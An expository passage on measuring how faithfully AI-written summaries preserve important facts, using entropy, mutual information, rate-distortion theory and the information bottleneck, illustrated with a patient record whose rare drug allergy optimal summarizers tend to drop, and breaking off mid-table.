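# Judging the faithfulness of AI summaries as task-dependent lossy compression

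## What a summary loses, and how information theory measures loss

A summary is a short text that people read in place of a longer one, the source. Large language models now write many summaries. Hospitals use these models to condense patient records, and programs called ambient scribes turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a clinical note. A summary is a form of lossy compression. Like a JPEG image, it is smaller than the original, and nobody can fully rebuild the original from it. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, measures how much information a compressed version keeps and how much it loses. It is less clear whether those measures can identify the losses that matter to a reader.

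A summary of a patient's record can correctly state the patient's age, reason for admission and current medication but omit a penicillin allergy. Every sentence in it is true, yet a doctor who relies on it may prescribe penicillin. Commercial products make errors of this kind. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with a real patient, through three AI scribes. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and got an answer, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status.

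### Omission and commission

An omission is information that the source establishes and the summary does not convey. A commission error is a statement in the summary that the source contradicts or does not support; researchers on language models usually call it a hallucination. Allergy and medication failures were the largest group in the scribe audit, at 111 of 618 verified findings, and included both omissions and commission errors. In a recorded consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies is unintelligible, yet one scribe's note lists an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone with a suspected heart attack.

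Research has mostly focused on commission errors, as Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) observe in *OmitEHR*, because a checker can look in the source for support for each claim in the summary. An omission leaves no claim to check. The usual definition of a "faithful" summary reflects this focus. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people annotate summaries, a sentence counts as faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. This definition doesn't cover missing content, so an empty summary would pass. Completeness is a separate quality, so *ReFeed* (2025), a method for revising summaries, keeps feedback about factual inconsistencies apart from feedback about missing key content.

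A summary can make only claims that the source supports and still leave out the main points. *LOOMSUM* (2026), a paper on summarizing long documents that mix text and tables, calls this "grounded omission." In its example, three methods filled their summaries with supported statements about monetary policy and money markets but left out the four claims about foreign exchange that the reference summary emphasized. Automatic graders can confuse omissions with unsupported statements. Fox and colleagues cite a test by the UK medicines regulator in which a language model did so when grading synthetic radiology reports, while radiologists treated the two as different faults.

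Estimates of how common omissions are vary widely between evaluations. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians on 147 AI summaries of patient charts. The comments mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations five times. One physician noticed that a summary had left out a patient's work-up for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarized notes described it. The tool used a GPT-4 model from March 2023 that accepted little input, so these counts are weak evidence about current models. They also include only the omissions that a physician noticed. Lin and colleagues cite an evaluation of emergency department summaries in which the difference was much smaller, with omissions in 47% of summaries and hallucinations in 42%.

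The scribe audit shows where some of that spread comes from. Earlier audits by human reviewers had put omissions at 54% to 86% of all errors, while Fox and colleagues put them at 23.1%. They then had the same reviewing model check a sample of their candidate errors twice, and it upheld 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The strict instruction allowed a reviewer to reject a candidate as immaterial, among other grounds, so the error count depends partly on a judgment about what matters.

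Some definitions of omission already include a judgment about which facts matter. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written discharge instructions, counts missing information as an omission only if it was clinically salient and "necessary for safe and effective patient care". This is sensible in a clinic but awkward for a theory of loss, because someone must decide which facts are necessary before anyone can count omissions. The broader definition used here avoids this problem by counting every missing fact as an omission. Most omissions are then harmless, and a separate measure has to assess how serious each one is.

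Loss is counted in facts, and deleting a sentence does not always delete a fact. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* when they built test notes with known gaps. Of 1,791 facts they located in clean clinical notes, 574 appeared in more than one place. They made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, and 71 passed verification. Most of the rest failed because the fact survived somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally.

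### Entropy, and a record with four facts

Information theory treats a source as one draw from a set of possible sources, each with its own probability. Although the record on a doctor's screen is fixed, a summarizing program has to handle whichever record comes next, and its average performance depends on how common each kind of record is.

The basic quantity is surprise. As Yang, Mandt and Theis (2023), in *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression*, define it, the surprise of an outcome *x* with probability P(*x*) is −log₂ P(*x*), measured in bits. An outcome with probability one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another. Entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes:

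H(X) = Σ P(*x*) × log₂(1/P(*x*))

Here X stands for the source before anyone has looked at it, and Σ means a sum over every value *x* it could take. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that nearly always lands heads has an entropy close to zero, since there is little left to find out. Entropy is also the lowest average number of bits needed to store the source and recover it perfectly.

For example, a very small patient record might hold four yes/no facts. One is whether the patient has a drug allergy, which 2% of patients do. The other three are routine facts, each true for half of all patients. The four facts are independent, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest.

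| Fact | Probability of "yes" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 0.02 | 0.02 × 5.644 + 0.98 × 0.029 = 0.141 bits |
| Each routine fact | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit |
| Whole record | | 0.141 + 3 × 1 = 3.141 bits |

In the first row, 5.644 is the surprise of finding an allergy, log₂(1/0.02), and 0.029 is the surprise of finding none, log₂(1/0.98). Because the facts are independent, their entropies add up to the entropy of the whole record.

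The allergy, the one fact in the record that could kill the patient, accounts for about 4.5% of the record's entropy. This is partly because entropy is an average over patients. For a patient who has the allergy, the record has a surprise of 8.644 bits, and the allergy supplies 5.644 of them, nearly two thirds. But 49 patients in 50 don't have it, and for them the entry carries almost no surprise. The share is also small because surprise depends only on rarity. If the allergy were replaced with an old bunion operation that 2% of patients have had, every number in the table would stay the same.

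### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Write Z for the summary. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a set of lecture notes, gives the formula

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about the source that remains, on average, once the reader has seen the summary. If the summary reveals nothing, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero. If the reader can reconstruct the source exactly, nothing remains to subtract and the mutual information equals the source's full entropy. Cases in between are easiest to see with a coin. Suppose somebody reports the result of a fair toss and gets it wrong 11% of the time, at random. The remaining uncertainty is the entropy of an 11% event, which is 0.5 bits, so the report conveys half a bit of the original one.

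What a summary conveys in this sense depends on both its wording and the rule that produced it. Suppose a program mentions an allergy whenever the record lists one. If its summary doesn't mention allergies, a reader who knows the rule can conclude that the patient has none, so the summary fully conveys the allergy fact. A second program never mentions allergies. Its summaries can look identical to those of the first, but they reveal nothing about allergies. The faulty summary in the patient record example comes from a program of the second kind, which conveys the three routine facts exactly but treats allergic and non-allergic patients alike. The formula also assumes that the reader knows which rule was used. A doctor who mistakes the second program for the first will take an uninformative omission to mean "no allergy", and mutual information does not account for that mistake.

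### Rate, distortion and the best possible trade

Rate is how much information the summary is allowed to carry. Engineers measure it in bits. For a text, it can also be the summary's length as a share of the source's length. A distortion measure, written d(*x*, *z*), assigns a penalty of zero or more to each pair of source *x* and summary *z*. For images, the traditional choice is the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction.

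Lowering the rate tends to raise the distortion, and Shannon's rate-distortion function describes the best trade between them:

R(D) = min I(X; Z), subject to E[d(X, Z)] ≤ D

D is the highest average distortion the user will tolerate. E[d(X, Z)] is the distortion a given summarizing rule produces, averaged over all sources and any randomness in the rule. The minimum is over all possible rules for turning sources into summaries. R(D) is therefore the least information about the source that a rule can convey while keeping average distortion at or below D. According to Yang and colleagues, R(D) depends only on the probabilities of the sources and the choice of distortion measure.

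In the fair coin example, let a wrong report count as a loss of 1 and a correct one as 0. A user who tolerates no errors needs 1 bit per toss. A user who tolerates errors in half of all reports needs no bits, because blind guessing is right half the time. A user who tolerates errors in 11% of reports needs half a bit, the same amount the unreliable report above conveyed. Raising the tolerance from 0% to 11% therefore saves as many bits per toss as raising it from 11% to 50%. In general, the curve never rises as the tolerance grows, and it is convex, so each further step of equal size saves no more than the one before.

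R(D) is a limit that a working system may not reach. In theory, a coder can approach it by compressing very many sources together in long blocks. But each summary has to make sense on its own, and Yang and colleagues note that codes for single samples generally need a higher rate.

In lossy compression, the output *z* need not look like the input *x*, which matters for summaries. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, although most work in the field assumes that the output is a damaged copy of the input. Distortion can be measured between a long record and a three-line note, provided that some output keeps the average distortion finite. They define distortion as the worst-case increase in prediction error, across a set of tasks, when someone predicts from Z instead of X. Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for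 Summarization*, adapt the rate-distortion function to text, using dissimilarity between summary and source as the distortion. They describe the search for the best similarity metric as an open research topic.

Rate-distortion theory works with any distortion measure. If the measure assigns zero distortion to every pair of source and summary, R(D) is zero and a blank page is an optimal summary. If it assigns infinite distortion to any departure from the source, only a lossless copy will do, and the required rate is the full entropy, which is 3.141 bits for the patient record. Both results are mathematically correct but useless to a doctor. Infinitely many other measures lie between these extremes, each with its own optimal summaries.

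### From source to summary to decision

A summary usually sits in the middle of a chain. Someone writes a record, a model condenses it, and a doctor decides on a treatment after reading the result. Write W for whatever comes out at the end, whether a decision or a second summary made from the first. If whoever produces W has access to Z and no other access to the source, the three form what mathematicians call a Markov chain, X → Z → W, and the data processing inequality applies:

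I(X; W) ≤ I(X; Z)

Nothing done with a summary can add information about its source. The information that the summary Z and any text W derived from it together give about the source X equals I(X; Z) plus whatever W adds once Z is known, which is zero because W came from Z alone. The same information also equals I(X; W) plus whatever Z adds once W is known, which cannot be negative. So I(X; W) cannot be larger than I(X; Z).

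The faulty summary of the patient record has zero mutual information with the allergy, so any decision based on the summary alone does too. Even a skilled doctor would give the drug to patients with the allergy exactly as often as to patients without it, and a stronger AI model reading the same summary would do no better. But facts in real records are correlated, so an unusual choice of antibiotic in the summary may be evidence of an allergy that the summary leaves out. That evidence is already part of I(X; Z), so the inequality still holds.

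The doctor can break the chain by asking the patient or opening the full record. Kahl and colleagues similarly suggest that physicians may need workflows with access to the source data. But the doctor needs a reason to look, and a summary that omits something may not provide one.

A summary can still help a reader. The inequality concerns all the information present in a text, which an ideal reader would extract in full, but a busy reader may miss some of it. Kahl and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 million patient encounters in which clinicians spent over five minutes reviewing a single chart. A doctor with less time than that might miss an allergy on page forty of the record but see it at once in a good summary.

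The inequality also applies equally to every lost bit, whether it concerns the allergy or the bunion operation, and so does the rest of the theory until someone chooses a distortion measure d(*x*, *z*). That measure could be the summary's dissimilarity from the text, the information it fails to convey about some chosen quantity, a loss of meaning in some stricter sense, or the harm to a reader who acts on the summary, known as decision loss. Since the patient record has only sixteen possible states, anyone can work out by hand the distortion each candidate assigns to the missing allergy. A usable measure has to assign a large distortion to that gap and a small one to the many gaps no reader would mind, or else it only rewards length. Which distortion measure, if any, is large exactly when a summary omits what the reader needed?

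## Rate-distortion limits when loss means dissimilarity from the text

The most direct way to measure a summary's loss is by how dissimilar it is to its source. This is attractive because a computer can score any pair of texts without anyone having to say who will read the summary or why. Arda and Yener built their 2025 framework on this measure and proved a limit that applies to every summarizer, human or machine.

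### A compressed file that people read

Nobody reads the bits of a compressed photograph, so the encoder can produce any string that a decoder can turn back into a picture. Distortion then measures how much the decoded picture differs from the original. People read a summary directly, without a decoder, so its form matters as well as its size, and distortion has to measure how much the summary itself differs from the source.

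In the framework, texts and summaries are strings of symbols from a fixed alphabet. The symbols can be characters or tokens, the words and word fragments that language models work with. A source produces a random text T, and a summarizer assigns a probability to every possible summary S of that text. A program that always writes the same summary of a given text is a special case that assigns that summary probability 1. Rate is the expected length of the summary as a share of the text's length, so a 200-word summary of an 800-word article has a rate of 0.25.

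Arda and Yener then define a version of Shannon's function for summarizers:

R_S(D) = min (1/L̄) × I(T; S | ℓ(T)), subject to E[d(T, S)] ≤ D

Here ℓ(T) is the length of the text, L̄ is the average length over all texts, and the minimum is over all summarizers. Unlike the ordinary rate-distortion function, this formula treats the texts of each length separately, averages the results, and divides by L̄, which turns an amount of information into a share of the text. The unit of information is the most that one symbol can carry, which is one bit for an alphabet of two symbols.

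Arda and Yener's main theorem is that any summarizer with an average distortion of D or less must have a rate of at least R_S(D). They prove it by counting the possible strings of each length. Because that number is limited, a summary's entropy is at most roughly its length. The information it gives about the text can't exceed that entropy. Keeping average distortion at or below D takes a minimum amount of information, so the summary must be long enough to hold that much. The count is slightly off for a single text, so they consider many texts summarized together. The error per text approaches zero as the number of texts grows.

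The theorem sets a floor and does not promise that any summarizer reaches it.

### An example with four texts

Arda and Yener illustrate the limit with a source that produces four equally likely strings, each four symbols long. Three simple summarizers achieve these results:

| Summary length | Rate | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 symbols | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 symbols | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 symbol | 0.25 | 0.75 |

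An example with a burglar alarm gives the same numbers. Each text is a log of four nights, with 1 for an alarm and 0 for a quiet night, and the possible logs are 0000, 1000, 1100 and 1110. The reader wants to know how many alarms there were, so distortion is the difference between the number of alarms in the log and the number in the summary. A summary of three symbols can show up to three alarms, so the distortion is zero. With two symbols, the summary of 1110 omits one alarm and the others omit none, for an average distortion of 1/4. With one symbol, the summary of 1100 omits one alarm and the summary of 1110 omits two, for an average of 3/4.

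A summarizer could instead write 0 for every log. It would miss zero, one, two or three alarms, an average of 1.5. Since its output is always the same, it conveys no information about the log, so R_S(1.5) is zero. The curve falls steadily from D = 0 and reaches zero at D = 1.5.

At zero distortion, the summary must distinguish four equally likely logs. That takes 2 bits for a text of four symbols, so the curve starts at 0.5 bits per symbol. The three-symbol summarizer needs 0.75. A file compressor could reach 0.5 by labelling the logs 00, 01, 10 and 11, which a decoder would map back to the logs. But a person would read 11 as two alarms, and no two-symbol string can show three. A summary that people can read therefore needs the third symbol, which the bound leaves out because it counts only information.

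### Finding the best summarizer by iteration

For anything larger, a computer has to search for the minimum. Arda and Yener adapt the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method for calculating rate-distortion functions. For texts of a given length, it works as follows:

1. Choose a negative number β, which sets how heavily distortion counts, and start with an arbitrary summarizing rule.
2. Work out how often the rule produces each summary over all texts. Call this frequency r(*s*).
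3. Replace the rule. For each text *t*, give each summary *s* a probability proportional to r(*s*) × e^(β × d(*t*, *s*)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rule stops changing, then calculate its mutual information and its average distortion.

The third step favors summaries that are close to the text and also common overall. Common summaries keep the rate low because a summary that fits many texts carries little information about which one it came from. Nearly every text gets the same summary when β is close to zero, while closeness to the text matters most when β is strongly negative. Each value of β gives one point on the curve, so running the procedure with many values traces the whole curve.

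### The test on news articles

The algorithm needs the probability of every text, which nobody has for real writing. The dataset that Arda and Yener use, CNN/DailyMail, contains about 300,000 news articles averaging about 800 tokens each. Its vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so there are about 10^50 possible strings of just ten tokens. No collection of articles is large enough to estimate probabilities for that many strings by counting.

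Arda and Yener also needed a distortion measure. Researchers have proposed many ways to score how similar a summary is to its text, including word overlap, neural networks, judgments by language models and mutual information, and they usually prefer the score that agrees best with human ratings. Arda and Yener instead chose a measure that makes the mathematics easy. A language model converts the text and the summary into embeddings, long lists of numbers that place texts with similar content near each other, and distortion is the squared distance between the two embeddings.

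To get a probability distribution, they fit a multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve in many dimensions, to the embeddings of articles of similar length. The rate-distortion function then has a known solution:

R_S(D) = (1/L̄) × Σ p(*l*) × Σ ½ log(λ / D′)

The outer sum is over text lengths *l*, and the inner sum is over independent directions in the space of embeddings. In each direction, λ is the variance among articles and D′ is the distortion under the best compression rule. Reverse water-filling sets D′ using one level *c* for all directions, chosen to give the desired total distortion. If the variance in a direction exceeds *c*, the rule keeps enough information to reduce the distortion to *c*. Otherwise it keeps none, and the distortion equals the variance. The best compression in this sense therefore first discards whatever differs least between articles.

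Arda and Yener compared the resulting curve with three older summarizers, one based on Facebook's BART model and two on Google's PEGASUS. BART and one PEGASUS model were trained on CNN/DailyMail and performed about equally well. The other PEGASUS model, trained on a different set of news summaries, did worse. The curve lay below all three, as a lower bound should. Arda and Yener take the ranking as confirmation that squared distance between embeddings is a reliable distortion measure, but three models are limited evidence for that. A summarizer can score badly on an unfamiliar dataset because its summaries are shorter or differ in style, and they did not test whether the distance grows when a summary leaves out an important fact.

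The approximation also fails near zero distortion. The estimated curve rises to infinity there because embeddings consist of continuous numbers, and specifying a continuous number exactly takes infinitely many bits. But a "summarizer" that returns the article unchanged has zero distortion at a rate of 1, so the curve is not a lower bound in this region. The theorem holds for the true distribution of texts, which a Gaussian fit to embeddings only approximates.

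### Dropping the allergy

The patient record example, with its rare allergy and three routine facts, needs no approximation. A natural measure of dissimilarity is the share of the four facts that a reader would get wrong after reading the summary and guessing the likelier answer for any missing fact.

Suppose the summary has room for three facts.

| Omitted fact | Reader's best guess | Chance the guess is wrong | Average error over four facts |
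|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | No allergy | 0.02 | 0.02 / 4 = 0.005 |
| One routine fact | Yes or no | 0.5 | 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 |

Leaving out a routine fact produces 25 times as much error as leaving out the allergy, so a summarizer that minimizes this distortion will always omit the allergy. It does this because allergies are rare, which also makes a doctor unlikely to guess that one is there.

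The theoretical optimum has the same fault even when a summary can convey part of a fact, as an unreliable report does. For independent yes/no facts, the best rule is reverse water-filling, which allows the same error rate in each fact until that rate reaches what blind guessing would give. Guessing "no allergy" is wrong only 2% of the time, so the allergy is the first fact the rule drops. When the user tolerates an average error of 0.02 per fact, the summary conveys nothing about the allergy but still uses 2.58 bits on the routine facts to keep the error in each down to 2%.

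Squared distance between embeddings, like a count of wrong facts, does not measure danger. An embedding is less crude than a count, and a word like "anaphylaxis" might shift it noticeably. But if one sentence in a forty-page record barely shifts the embedding, a summary can omit that sentence with almost no added distortion, whatever the sentence is about.

### Adding naturalness

Researchers on image compression ran into a different weakness of distortion measures. A reconstruction that minimizes average error is often blurry, and Stavrou, Serra and Kountouris (2026), in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, note that one with low distortion can still be implausible or "semantically misleading". In 2019 Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli proposed a second constraint for this reason. Their rate-distortion-perception function is

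R(D, P) = min I(X; X̂), subject to E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D and δ(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

where X̂ is the reconstruction and δ measures how far the distribution of reconstructions is from the distribution of originals. Distortion compares each picture with its own copy. The perception constraint compares the whole collection of copies with the whole collection of originals, so that the copies look like real pictures.

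Arda and Yener (2025), in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-off in Summarization*, extend their framework in the same way. They define a summarizer rate-distortion-perception function, show that it sets the performance limit for any summarizer, and give an algorithm for calculating it and a method for estimating it from data. Summaries raise a difficulty that photographs do not, because a good summary of a news article does not look like a news article. They therefore allow the reference distribution, which could be a collection of summaries by skilled writers, to differ from the source distribution.

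Requiring summaries to look natural does little for the allergic patient, because it can make a summary more convincing without making it any more informative about the patient. Suppose the reference is a set of summaries by careful doctors who report every allergy, and 2% of these summaries mention one. A program that never mentions allergies differs from this reference by only 0.02 in total variation, a common choice of δ that runs from 0 to 1, so it would satisfy a limit of P = 0.02. A second program could mention an allergy in 2% of its summaries, chosen at random without looking at the record. It would match the reference exactly and satisfy even P = 0. Among 10,000 patients, it would on average miss 196 of the 200 real allergies and invent another 196.

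A constraint on a named task does more, because it can force the compression to keep information the task needs. *The Hidden Perception Constraint in Task-Aware Compression* (Liyanaarachchi, Akkoc and colleagues, 2026) studies data compressed for a classifier, such as one that decides whether a patient has a disease, with limits on both average distortion and the classifier's error rate. It proves that reaching the lowest possible error rate always requires at least enough bits to convey the sender's own best answer to the classifier's question. In the patient record, if the question is whether the patient has an allergy, that is 0.141 bits. A program that never mentions allergies is wrong about 2% of patients, so it already meets a 2% error limit, but a 1% limit would force it to convey something about allergies. With either limit, somebody has to decide beforehand that allergies are the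 task.

### Counting unanswered questions

A distortion measure can also ignore wording and similarity and count what a reader can no longer find out. Claypoole, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory*, propose representing a document by the questions it answers. A language model breaks the document into one-sentence statements, arranged from the main point down to the details, and turns each statement into one or more questions with answers. It then splits overlapping questions until no two share content. A summary's distortion is the fraction of these questions that it does not help answer, and its rate is its length.

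Claypoole and colleagues vary the summary length to get what they call an operational curve for each summarizing method, and they compare methods using these curves. Each curve shows what a method achieved on a particular document, not the limit on what any method could achieve.

*Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (Gong, Sur and colleagues, 2026) adds an ideal curve for comparison. If one level of the hierarchy has N questions and a summary answers *k* of them, its distortion is N − *k*. The length needed to answer a question is the number of words in the statement that answers it. Each answered question reduces distortion by the same amount, so the ideal summary for a given *k* consists of the *k* shortest statements.

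They tested the method on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension passages that average about 5,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 built the hierarchies and wrote the questions, a range of models summarized the passages at increasing lengths, and GPT-4.1 mini answered the questions from the summaries alone. Larger models generally lost less at a given length. Two small models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, did about as well as larger ones below 300 words, but made little use of the extra length beyond 500 words.

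With some summaries, the question-answering model even answered fewer questions as the summaries got longer. A true rate-distortion function never rises with a larger budget, because a writer with more room can always use the shorter version. Gong and colleagues suggest that longer summaries may contain inconsistencies or hallucinations that lead the model to answer wrongly. The operational curves of the 2025 proposal would not show this effect, because at each length they plot the best result achieved at that length or below.

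The new measure works better for the patient record. The record answers four questions, and a summary with room for only three facts leaves one unanswered, so the distortion is one quarter whichever fact is dropped. A summarizer no longer scores better by guessing that a patient has no allergy, because any question the summary does not answer counts as lost, even if the answer is easy to guess.

But all four omissions now produce the same distortion, so the ideal curve favors the one that makes the summary shortest. If the other facts are "non-smoker", "lives alone" and "takes aspirin", the statement "had an anaphylactic reaction to penicillin" is the longest, and the ideal three-fact summary leaves it out. Weighting the levels of the hierarchy differently could prevent this, but Gong and colleagues say that those weights depend on the task and are "implicit", and they count every question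 within a level equally. The levels also follow the emphasis of the original document, so an allergy is likely to be a detail in a record about a broken hip. The score also depends on which questions the model generated, and a fact that none of them covers can be omitted without changing the distortion.

### Averages, single patients and weights

R_S(D) limits the average distortion over everything a source produces, so it cannot show whether any one summary is good. In the alarm example, the summary "0" for four quiet nights has no distortion and a rate of 0.25, below the 0.5 at which the curve starts. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because busier logs need longer summaries. For the same reason, a summary that lies on the curve may be useless to its reader. When a summarizer drops the allergy, 49 patients in 50 get a record with no errors, and the fiftieth gets one with a quarter of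 the facts wrong. The summarizer's seller could truthfully report an average error rate of only 0.5% of facts, although it misses every allergy.

One response is to measure the worst-case error instead of the average. A fact's rarity then no longer reduces the error from leaving it out, because omitting any fact will make that fact wrong for some patient. The worst-case error is one quarter whether the summary omits the allergy or a routine fact, the same tie that counting questions produced.

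Breaking the tie correctly requires weights. Suppose an error about the allergy counts *w* times as much as an error about a routine fact. On average, dropping the allergy then adds 0.02 × *w* to the distortion and dropping a routine fact adds 0.5, so the best summarizer keeps the allergy whenever *w* is greater than 25. Arda and Yener's theorem covers this weighted measure as well as the unweighted one, and their algorithm would find the best summaries under it. Neither determines *w*, and a doctor would want a value far below 25 for the equally rare bunion operation.

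## Mutual information and the information bottleneck

Nobody can weight every fact in a real document by hand, so some researchers look for a score that needs neither weights nor a task. The obvious candidate is the mutual information between source and summary, I(X; Z), which measures how much a summary reveals about its source, regardless of wording. In rate-distortion theory, this quantity is the rate, and the aim is to keep it low. When it is used as a quality score, higher is better, so the best summary of a given length is the one that reveals the most about its source.

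### A score that needs no task

Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *COSMIC*, give this score a theoretical basis. They imagine a politician who relies on an adviser's briefing. The adviser has succeeded if the politician makes the same decisions as after reading the original documents. In formal terms, the full text determines the answer C to some question, a reader guesses C from the summary, and the error rate is the share of texts for which the guess is wrong. Their main result holds for every such question:

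R_C(error rate) ≤ I(X; Z)

R_C is the rate-distortion function of the answer, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, so by definition it is the least information about the answer that guesses with a given error rate can carry. The proof uses the data processing inequality. Because the guess comes from the summary alone, it can't carry more information about the answer than the summary carries about the source, so the summary must carry at least R_C. For a yes/no question with evenly split answers, R_C is the curve from the fair coin example. If a summarizer conveys only half a bit about its sources, at least 11% of the guesses made from its summaries will therefore be wrong.

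Low mutual information thus guarantees errors, but a reader can still make them when it is high, so Darrin and colleagues call high mutual information a "requisite condition" for good predictions. In the patient record example, a summary that gives the three routine facts and omits the allergy conveys 3 of the record's 3.141 bits. The allergy question has an entropy of only 0.141 bits, so the bound doesn't rule out answering it perfectly from this summary. But the reader learns nothing about allergies and misses every allergic patient.

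Darrin and colleagues also prove that, on any question, the best possible reader of a summary is wrong at most 1 − 2^(−H(X|Z)) of the time, where H(X|Z) is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Omitting the allergy leaves 0.141 bits and a maximum error rate of 9.3%, while omitting a routine fact leaves 1 bit and a maximum of 50%. By this standard, too, the allergy is the safest fact to omit. The bound is also of little use for longer texts, because just ten bits of remaining uncertainty raise it to 99.9%.

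The proof of the ceiling also holds only for discrete texts, not for the estimates that Darrin and colleagues compute in practice. To estimate mutual information, they convert texts and summaries to embeddings and fit a mixture of four bell curves to them. Embeddings are continuous, and the continuous version of entropy can be negative. Their estimates of H(X|Z) for the models they list run from about −5 to −19, which would make the ceiling a negative error rate.

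The case for the score therefore depends on experiments. Darrin and colleagues ran four classifiers on news articles and on summaries of them by many different models. The classifiers judged sentiment, emotion, policy topic and whether ChatGPT had written the text, and a summary counted as good if it got the same label as its article. Mutual information correlated with performance on these tasks at 0.56 to 0.63. BERTScore, an older measure of text similarity, correlated at 0.58 to 0.75, slightly better on three of the tasks and clearly better on the fourth. Mutual information better predicted whether a summary had a similar embedding to its article (0.81 against 0.61). None of these tests depends on a single rare fact, because an article's sentiment or topic usually shows in many of its sentences, and a summary can omit most of them and still get the same label.

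Mutual information also counts patterns that no human reader would notice. A program could signal an allergy by writing "the patient was" instead of "patient was", and the score would be as high as if the summary had stated the allergy. Darrin and colleagues warn that such patterns could give a high score to a summary that people can't understand.

### Estimating information with language models

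Many AI systems now pass summaries from one model to another. A small "compressor" model condenses long documents, and a larger "predictor" model answers questions from the result. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, propose mutual information as a way to judge the compressor on its own. Their estimator works as follows:

1. Collect N documents and have the compressor write several summaries of each.
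2. For each summary *z*, use a language model to calculate its probability given its own document, p(*z* | own document).
3. Calculate its probability given each of the N documents in turn, and take the average.
4. Divide the first probability by the second and take the logarithm. The estimate is the average of these logarithms over all summaries.

A generic summary such as "the patient received treatment" is about equally likely given any document, so the ratio is near 1 and its logarithm is near zero. A specific summary is much more likely given its own document than given the others. Compressors with 1 to 3 billion parameters sometimes assigned high probabilities to nonsense, so He and colleagues mostly calculated the probabilities with a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters from a different family.

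They applied the method to synthetic patient histories (LongHealth), company financial reports (FinanceBench), scientific papers (QASPER), chat logs (WildChat) and web pages (FineWeb). Larger compressors generally conveyed more information in fewer words. The most cited number is a correlation of −0.84, on factual questions about web pages, between the information in the summaries and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the correct answer. The introduction describes this information as per token, while the results section plots total mutual information. Either way, more informative summaries went with better predictions among compressors from one model family, Llama.

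A larger predictor made up for little of what a weak compressor lost, which fits the data processing inequality. On the patient histories, increasing the compressor from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 60%, while increasing the predictor from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by at most 12%.

The estimate has a low cap, however. The average in step 3 includes the summary's own document, so it is at least 1/N of the probability in step 2. The ratio therefore can't exceed N, and the estimate can't exceed log N. He and colleagues used 20 documents in each of the three question-answering datasets, which caps the estimate at log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. Each patient history is more than 5,000 words long, but a summary reaches the cap if it identifies which of the 20 documents it came from, and a patient's name may be enough for that. He and colleagues prove the cap and observe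 this saturation. On the financial reports, estimates levelled off with compressors of only 3 billion parameters.

One of their own failures shows what the estimate can miss. The question was which heart procedure a Mr. Fisher had in May 1995. The summary described his admission in March 2020, a urethral operation, an antibiotic and an antifungal drug, but omitted the stent doctors had placed in 1995, which appears in the record under "Other Diagnoses". The summary's name, dates and treatments would easily distinguish Mr. Fisher's record from other patients' records, so the summary should score close to the maximum under the formula.

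He and colleagues sorted the compressors' errors into three groups. In 36.3% the summary contained a wrong answer, in 33.3% it contained no answer, and in 30.4% it left out details that the answer needed. For example, one summary replaced a list that included the lungs, liver, heart and bone with "multiple metastases". If every missing fact counts as an omission, the last two groups are both omissions and make up 63.7% of the errors.

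The compressor made these omissions even though it had seen the question. For the three question-answering datasets, the instructions told it to include only information needed to answer the question. There, the estimator measures information about the document once the question is known, I(X; Z | Q). For the chat logs and some of the web pages, the compressors saw no question, but the instructions still described the summary's purpose. Chat summaries had to keep details that could be useful as a language model's memory, and web summaries had to keep details needed to answer likely questions. Because these instructions told the compressors what mattered, the results are weaker evidence for a score that needs no task than the name "task-agnostic" suggests.

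### Naming what the reader wants to predict

The alternative is to specify what the information should be about. Rate-distortion theory leaves the choice of distortion measure open, and Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, call making that choice arbitrarily "arbitrary feature selection". For example, a transcript of speech needs far fewer bits than a recording and keeps all the words, but it loses the voice. Whether that is a good compression depends on whether the user wants to know what somebody said or who said it.

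Their solution is to name a second variable, Y, the relevance variable. For speech, Y could be the transcript or the speaker's identity. The best summarizing rule is then the one that achieves

min I(X; Z) − β × I(Z; Y)

The first term is how much the summary reveals about the source, which now counts against the summary again. The second is how much it reveals about Y, which counts in its favor. The summary is made from the source alone, so it can't reveal more about Y than the source does. The number β, zero or greater, sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. A further bit about the source is worth including only if it brings more than 1/β bits about Y. At β = 0 the best summary is blank. As β grows, the best summary keeps finer detail, provided the detail helps to predict Y.

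In the patient record, let Y be whether the patient has the allergy, and set β = 2.

| Summary | I(X; Z), bits | I(Z; Y), bits | I(X; Z) − 2 × I(Z; Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One routine fact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Allergy status | 0.141 | 0.141 | −0.141 |
| All four facts | 3.141 | 0.141 | 2.859 |

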